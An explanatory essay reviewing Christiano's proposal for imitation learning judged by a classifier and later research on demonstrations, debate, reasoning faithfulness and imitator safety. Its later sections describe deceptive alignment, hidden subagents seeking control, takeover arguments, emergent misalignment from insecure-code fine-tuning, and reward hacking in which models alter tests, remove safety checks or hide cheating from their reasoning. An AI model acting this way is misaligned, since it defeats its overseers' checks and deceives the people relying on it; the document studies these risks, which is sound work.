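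Christiano gives a video-game example in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. Hugh, the human player, sometimes collects a star, which the AI can't learn to do, and Eva learns the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". An AI trained to satisfy that rule will chase stars it can't get and may score very few points, even if it could have matched Hugh's score in another way. Hugh responds by finding out what the rule is and no longer collecting stars. Eva then has to learn a different rule, and the process repeats.

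This won't always work. Christiano defines the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities as what both can do in ways that Eva can't tell apart, and this may be much less than either can do alone. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can move, but moving isn't in the intersection because Eva can tell walking from crawling.

Eva's classifier divides all the ways of completing a task into a set H, labeled "Hugh", and a set A, labeled "Arthur". The intersection can do the task if Eva can't learn a division where Hugh is unable to succeed in any of the ways in A and Arthur is unable to succeed in any of the ways in H. This marks the limit of the method because Eva must have found such a division if training fails. In that case, Arthur isn't completing the task, Hugh always does, and Eva can tell success from failure.

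Cohen thought this combined the worst of both approaches, or at least did no better than imitation. But it does much better in the stacking example, where copying the unadjusted human constantly fails. When Hugh and Arthur have no method in common, Christiano turns to bootstrapping instead. For example, an AI assistant might let Hugh steer a game character by naming points to move to, so that the character's movements look like an AI's.

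### Whether the human can understand the classifier

Hugh can't avoid looking human unless he knows what Eva counts as human. If Eva uses a linear classifier, he may be able to read its weights. For anything more complex, Christiano suggests building a transparent classifier, training one to explain its judgments, or giving Hugh detailed feedback so that he can learn by trial and error. He called this a novel kind of transparency and said it was hard to know how difficult it would be without trying. It is easier in a game of this kind because Eva can commit to a classifier first, so Hugh has to understand only that one and not every classifier Eva might learn.

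He also suspected that researchers already adjust to their systems, without saying so, by choosing tasks and demonstrations that the systems can handle. Robotics researchers have since made this adjustment explicit and automatic, with an AI as the teacher. The teacher often has information that the student lacks, such as the exact distance to every obstacle. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls such a teacher "inimitable" because a student without that information can learn only the average of the teacher's actions.

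Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, penalize the teacher for being hard to copy. At each step they subtract from the teacher's reward the divergence between its choice of action and the student's:

r(s, a) − KL( π_T(·|s), π_S(·|s) ).

In one test, a maze contains lava and a safe path, and only the teacher can tell them apart. An ordinary teacher takes the path, and the student can't follow. The penalized teacher walks around the maze, which takes longer but is easy to copy. In other tests, a robot arm learned to keep out of its own camera's view while opening a drawer, and a drone learned to point its camera forward so that the student could see obstacles.

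The students did substantially better with these teachers, which is good evidence that adjusting the demonstration helps, but it doesn't show that a person could make the adjustments. The AI teachers had a written reward for the task and could practice for as long as it took, while Hugh has to work out what to change by understanding Eva.

### Style and quality

In text, style is the equivalent of the star. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) train a classifier on worked solutions and use its output to reward a language model. They warn that if the labels show only who wrote each solution, the classifier learns to recognize the writer's style instead of the quality of the reasoning.

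They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The model trained with authorship as the only label solved 31% of the problems. The reward ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Their remedy is to change the labels. If the model's solution reaches the same final answer as the expert's, it goes in the "good" group with the expert's solutions. The "bad" group contains the model's other solutions and copies of expert solutions that the researchers spoiled, for instance by flipping a plus sign or changing a number. Both groups now contain both styles, so style is a much weaker clue.

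Relabeling alone raised the share of problems solved to 56%. Adding the spoiled copies increased that share only a little, but it raised how often the reward ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones from 77% to 85%.

With larger models, the method beat plain imitation in seven of nine combinations of model and question set, counting only the best of three versions of the reward in each. In one of the stronger results, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the method solved 85.8% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 70.1% when trained by plain imitation and 89.0% when trained with an answer checker.

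Christiano would keep using the classifier to judge who did the task and have the expert remove the giveaway. Fanconi and colleagues leave the expert's demonstration unchanged and change what the classifier judges, so that the giveaway matters less. Their remedy takes less work because nobody has to redo a demonstration or understand the classifier. In the blocks example, their method would count a slow stack as good because it ends in the same pile, and the robot would learn what its user wanted.

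But it works only where someone can say which results count as the same, which is easy when the result is a number but hard when it is an essay. Like RARO, it also stays less close to the expert than Christiano wanted.

### Why single steps need reasons

So far the classifier has judged whole attempts, and the guarantee that the AI does about as well as the expert depends on that. But an AI often has to take only the next step, such as one move in a board game or the first action in a long plan. The guarantee doesn't carry over to single steps, because how good a step is depends on everything that follows from it. For example, a classifier that easily distinguishes won games from lost ones may fail to detect the move that lost a game.

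Small differences are also harder to detect in single moves than in whole games. A player who blunders on one move in a hundred is almost indistinguishable from an expert when judged one move at a time, but will blunder at least once in 63% of 100-move games.

Fanconi and colleagues planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions and had the classifier score every token (a word or part of a word). The score dropped most sharply within one token of the error 48% to 66% of the time, depending on the model, compared with about 12% by chance. But training on these detailed scores could work poorly. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 85.8% of the GSM8K problems when the classifier scored only the end of each solution during training, but 38.4% when it scored every token.

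Christiano proposed the *justified action*, a single step together with an explanation of why it is a good one. The classifier judges the explanation as well as the step, which he hoped would speed up learning and make the learned behavior more robust, though it requires more elaborate training data. The explanation doesn't have to be in ordinary language. For example, a Go program might make a move and, at the same time, predict which groups of stones a human expert would expect to live or die.

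In Arbital's copy of the 2015 post, Christiano also suggests training two AI systems together, one to choose and justify moves and the other to criticize them. A human can take either role while an AI takes the other, and the classifier's task is to identify the human in either role.

### Critics and debates

The well-known method most similar to this pairing is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a less capable judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) traces debate to a 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues. Early experiments with short debates did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, debate did better than advice from a single AI when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't.

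*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests a setup closer to Christiano's version. One AI proposes an answer to a code or logic problem, and another criticizes it. The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated its criticisms as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less with a critic involved.

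*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a critic model that grades mathematical proofs and lists their faults. If training rewards only the grade, the model can earn full reward by scoring a flawed proof correctly, even if it invents the flaws it lists. The developers therefore trained a second model to check whether the faults were real.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained with debate were less likely to exploit an AI judge than models trained with ordinary AI feedback. It still treats exploiting the judge as the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters. In Christiano's scheme, the classifier would identify the critic as an AI from its invented faults only if it could recognize them as invented.

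In related work, researchers check each step of a solution without using debate. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier research in which feedback on individual steps taught models mathematical reasoning better than feedback on final answers.

### Learning to judge actions

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, train a model to judge single steps before it imitates an expert. At each step of the expert's demonstrations, they ask the untrained model what it would do, and pair its suggestion with the expert's action if the two differ. They then show the model both actions in random order, and it reasons about them and picks one. They reward it for picking the expert's action and don't grade its reasoning. Ordinary imitation training comes next, optionally followed by reinforcement learning.

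They tested an 8-billion-parameter model on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and science experiments (ScienceWorld). One comparison isolates the value of giving reasons:

| What came before imitation and reinforcement learning | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3 | 90.8 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| Judging actions, no request to reason | 94.5 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 28.1 |
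| Judging actions with reasoning | 96.2 | 91.5 | 42.8 | 34.6 |

On the shopping tasks (WebShop) and science tasks (ScienceWorld), judging actions helped only when the model reasoned about them first. On the household tasks, the differences were small. Extra training time doesn't explain the science result. Without reinforcement learning, doubling the amount of imitation raised the ScienceWorld score only from 21.9 to 22.0, while judging followed by imitation raised it to 32.9. But on WebShop, doubling the imitation did nearly as well as adding the judging stage (31.4 and 32.0).

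These results support Christiano's hunch that reasons help an AI learn from demonstrations, but they came from a different method. He wanted the AI to imitate human explanations as well as actions. Liu and colleagues' method did better on every test than three others that train a model to reproduce written reflections or corrections, so models apparently learned more from working out their own reasons than from copying someone else's.

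### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An explanation is a weaker safeguard if it doesn't describe what led to the action. *Lie to Me* cites Cornish and Rogers, who tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, some with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones, so someone reading its explanations usually couldn't tell that a hint had helped.

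Liu and colleagues tested their model's reasons more directly, on 400 pairs of household actions. The model chose correctly 86.5% of the time when it could reason and 80.75% when it had to answer at once, so reasoning helped somewhat, but most correct choices didn't need it. When the researchers inserted a false argument for the wrong action, the trained model followed it 28% of the time, compared with 82% for the original model. This is good for reliability, but it also means the choice depends less on the written reasoning, so that reasoning is less informative about why the model acted.

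Christiano's Go example suggests a partial answer. A prediction that a group of stones will survive is right or wrong regardless of why the program chose its move, and a critic can dispute it without knowing why. Such explanations can help someone judge a step even if they don't show how the AI chose it, as long as the person or the classifier can check them.

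## Whether an imitator is safe, and the choice to do without outside rewards

Critics and explanations help people catch an imitator's mistakes, and Christiano also expected those mistakes to be fairly harmless. In Arbital's copy of the 2015 post, he says that even if such a system fails to do what its users want, "it is unlikely to pursue an adversarial goal". This claim still allows for incompetence and accidents, and he gives no argument for it in the post.

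Christiano later argued that imitation is safer than training on human ratings, because an imitator won't deliberately do anything the demonstrator wouldn't do, whereas a model trained on ratings may find creative and harmful ways to score well.

### The case that imitators are safe

Michael Cohen, who defended imitation in the exchange about block stacking, has since made the fullest case for this view with Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and argue that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An AI that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and easy to tell apart from one. Since an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, they conclude that it probably wouldn't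 do this.

Their conclusion is narrower than Christiano's claim because it concerns only extinction. An imitator could still pursue a hostile goal on a smaller scale, as some people do.

They then answer six objections, most of which involve a "subagent", a part of the imitator that develops its own aims and takes over the output.

### Hidden agents inside an imitator

Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that predicting a person well may require an AI to decide what to pay attention to and what to think about. Those decisions serve the goal of accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity and its resources, so the part of the AI that directs its attention will try to take control.

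Cohen and Hutter reply that this subagent would not understand that it could affect the world. To choose between actions, it needs a model of their consequences, and two models fit everything it has experienced. In the first, its choices affect only the calculation it belongs to, until the prediction comes out. In the second, they also affect the computer and, through it, the rest of the world. Because engineers build computers so that a running calculation doesn't disturb the outside world, the subagent has never seen such an effect. It should therefore prefer the first model, which is simpler.

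To compare actions, the subagent must predict what would follow from those it doesn't take, which requires rules connecting each possible choice to the state of the computer. The AI may already need a model of the planet, including the computer, to predict people, but that model covers only what the subagent actually does, so the rules would be extra. Cohen and Hutter's reply depends on those rules being a substantial addition.

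It also works best if the subagent cares only about the current prediction. In bootstrapping, the expert uses the AI's answers to produce the next demonstration. A subagent that cared about its accuracy over many rounds would have evidence that its answers influence later demonstrations, and a reason to use that influence.

Christiano's own objection, from 2016, is stranger, and he claims only that it may apply to the AI systems people will actually build. A good predictor assigns probability to many explanations of its data. One is that intelligent beings in another universe are producing the data because they suspect that a predictor is simulating them and want it to rely on their predictions. Once it did, they could make a few well-timed false predictions that led people to build an AI serving the beings' interests. The predictor might give this explanation significant probability because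 "intelligent beings pursuing their interests" is a simple idea.

Cohen and Hutter point out that the beings would have to guess which data to copy. At best they could pick at random from worlds that are important and easy to exploit. The predictor could skip the beings and pick from the same range of worlds directly. The two explanations then compare as follows:

| What the explanation must specify | With the beings | Without them |
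|---|---|---|
| Where the range of worlds comes from | The beings and their decision to do this | The range itself |
| Which world in the range is ours | Same cost | Same cost |
| Where in our world the data come from | Same cost | Same cost |

The beings help only if describing them and their decision takes less information than describing the range of worlds. Cohen and Hutter think this is very unlikely, and say that if it were true, people should believe that such beings are behind their own experience too. The argument depends on this comparison, which they support with a judgment of plausibility rather than a calculation.

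Deceptive alignment, which Hubinger and others described in 2019, means behaving well during training in order to pursue a different goal afterwards. Applied to imitation, the argument compares two neural networks that fit the demonstrations equally well. One works out what the person would do. The other contains a subagent with its own goal, which makes the network imitate well so that training won't change the subagent, and then tries to take control once training ends. Hubinger and others say only that deceptive alignment might happen, and their examples involve reinforcement learning.

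Cohen and Hutter doubt that such a subagent would believe that its world continues after the next update to the network and that the updated network is still itself, as it would need to. Neither belief helps it predict people, so nothing in training favors them. This argument seems less reassuring for language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about how developers train and deploy them. Such a model has the facts the subagent needs, even if imitation gives it no reason to act on them.

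They also doubt that the subagent could survive training. Some other part of the network has to work out what the person would do, and the subagent only approves the result, which they say a rock could do as well. Each update shifts the network's weights toward better predictions, and a subagent whose only workable choice is to approve can't control those shifts, so training should eventually replace it with something more useful.

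This is the main argument in their reply, because it applies even to a subagent that understands its situation. They admit that it isn't conclusive. It depends on how developers build the network, and it is harder to make if the subagent and the part that imitates share weights.

### Imperfect copies and people with powerful help

The basic argument assumes that an advanced imitator copies people almost perfectly. The block-stacking robot could not copy people that well, but its failures were harmless. A more worrying possibility is an accurate copy that very occasionally does something no person would do. Suppose this happens once in a million actions. The divergence of human from AI is then −ln(1 − 0.000001), or about a millionth of a nat per action, which is too small to have much effect on training. If copies of the AI take a billion actions a day, a thousand of those actions will be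 ones no person would take.

Taking control of the world would require many errors that fit together. If errors are independent, the chance of even ten in a row is 1 in 10⁶⁰. The danger is far greater if something coordinates them, such as a subagent waiting for an opportunity. The basic argument therefore works well for independent errors, but it can't rule out coordinated ones without the replies to the objections.

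Another of the six objections comes from David Krueger, an AI researcher, who warns that partway through training a network might learn to plan before it learns to plan with human limits. Cohen answers that people in the demonstrations never behave like planners trying to take over the world, so training would quickly rule out that kind of planning.

The argument also relies on what people have never done. Critics have objected that nobody has ever had the option of total control, so history doesn't show what people would do with it. The objection is stronger for bootstrapping, since a person with powerful assistants may be able to do things that no one could do before. Even ordinary imitation may not keep an AI at human level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers train models on writing from almost every source rather than from one person, and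 that these models can use software tools and work together in millions of copies.

The remaining premise, that very few people would accept human extinction, is reasonable but offers no protection from an imitator of someone who wants to rule. In bootstrapping, it also applies to the imitator only if the person's values survive every round of copying.

### What language models learn from bad demonstrations

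Developers often fine-tune language models, or train them further, by having them copy example answers. In 2025, Betley and colleagues did this to OpenAI's GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the model began praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked about things other than code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 they had registered in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

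Later studies have reproduced the effect, but not consistently. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They asked one of these two models to continue the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun, while the version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship".

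The misbehavior usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task. In 5 of 7 cases, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. But training on reckless medical advice affected all 12 models, and stopping early never worked as well there.

The security-course result may not hold for smaller models. In Nadaf's own experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the same kind of code framed as educational did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

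These experiments count against a strong version of Christiano's claim, because a model that copies demonstrations can become hostile in ways that none of the demonstrations showed. But he had well-meaning experts in mind, and the quality of the demonstrations makes a large difference. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on medical, legal and security advice. Models trained on subtly harmful advice gave misaligned answers on other subjects 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for models trained on good advice.

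Training on honest human mistakes also seems fairly safe. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on vulnerable code and incorrect mathematics that people had written. Misalignment rates were below 1%, excluding models that had become incoherent. Incorrect answers written by AI had a much stronger effect, and in health advice, making a quarter of the answers wrong was enough to cause misalignment. Similarly, Vetter and colleagues found that human-written texts about villains did not reliably make models misaligned, but AI-written questions and answers based on the same texts did. This is a concern for bootstrapping, because AI assistants contribute more to the demonstrations with each round.

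Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to characters the model learned from its original training text. Copying bad advice strengthens the model's tendency to act like a villain or a sarcastic adviser, which affects its answers on every subject. This amounts to a guess about what kind of person the model is copying, and conservative imitation is meant to avoid relying on such guesses.

Such guesses can go wrong even when the demonstrations are good. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the murderous Terminator in the first film.

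Still, a hostile answer to a question is much weaker evidence of danger than sustained pursuit of a hostile goal. The misalignment was also easy to reverse in the OpenAI study, where training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced GPT-4o's misaligned answers to 0.1%.

### Turning down a free reward

Christiano acknowledged that imitation can seem pointless where the environment already gives clear feedback. A Go program, for example, can be trained on whether it wins, so there is no obvious reason to train it to copy people. He still wanted research that avoided such rewards, because he suspected that using them was "inherently hard-to-scale". He also expected that more and more tasks would have no clear reward. Imitation might sometimes work better even where a reward was available, but he didn't want the case for it to depend on that.

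Avoiding these rewards now means giving up much performance. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without demonstrations. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The finished model, R1, also learned from some demonstrations. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 outperformed 96.3% of human participants on the programming site Codeforces.

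Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used reinforcement learning with proofs a computer can check. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes AlphaProof's performance at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad as worthy of a silver medal. By October 2026, AI was producing mathematics that no expert could have demonstrated, including the new results on open problems reported in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

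*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI as saying that writing Olympiad proofs in ordinary language required going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards. This supports Christiano's expectation that such rewards would run out.

Imitation also remained useful, since DeepSeek's smaller models did better when trained to copy R1's reasoning than when trained with the same reinforcement learning. But Cohen and Hutter's argument is about copying people, so it doesn't show that a model copying another AI is safe.

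### When a model can cheat the grader

Christiano's suspicion has held up better on safety. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage, for example by changing the tests that are supposed to check a program. Wang and colleagues compared two copies of an OpenAI reasoning model trained on the same programming tasks. One copy had a grader that didn't detect altered tests, and by the end of training that copy cheated about 80% of the time. The other copy, which had a stricter grader, almost never tried to cheat.

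Both models scored 0% on the researchers' main test of misalignment. But the cheating model was more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools to find the answer, and to remove safety checks that interfered with its task.

In another 2025 study, researchers at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in the company's own training environments then misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Results varied widely between models. One of the most misaligned, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned about the cheats from invented documents, misbehaved 12.8% of the time overall after reinforcement learning and 65% of the time in a test of whether it would frame a colleague. This model also became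 slightly worse when the researchers disabled the cheats, so cheating may not explain all of the change.

The comparison between the two OpenAI models suggests that the danger comes from a weak grader rather than from outside rewards in general. A program that checks formal proofs is very hard to fool, but a person or an AI judging a long research project may be easier to fool. Christiano's suspicion therefore applies most strongly when the AI is more capable than its grader.

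A common compromise is to reward a model for success but penalize it for moving away from an imitator. If the imitator would take some action with probability p, always taking it adds ln(1/p) to the divergence. For a one-in-a-million action, that is about 13.8 nats. At 0.02 points per nat, the penalty is only about 0.28 points, so taking the action raises the model's total score if it earns one extra point.

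In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue that this kind of penalty does not reliably keep a model safe. In the experiments by Golechha and colleagues, models learned to cheat at most of the penalty levels tested. A high penalty also seemed to make them cheat more often without mentioning it in their written reasoning.
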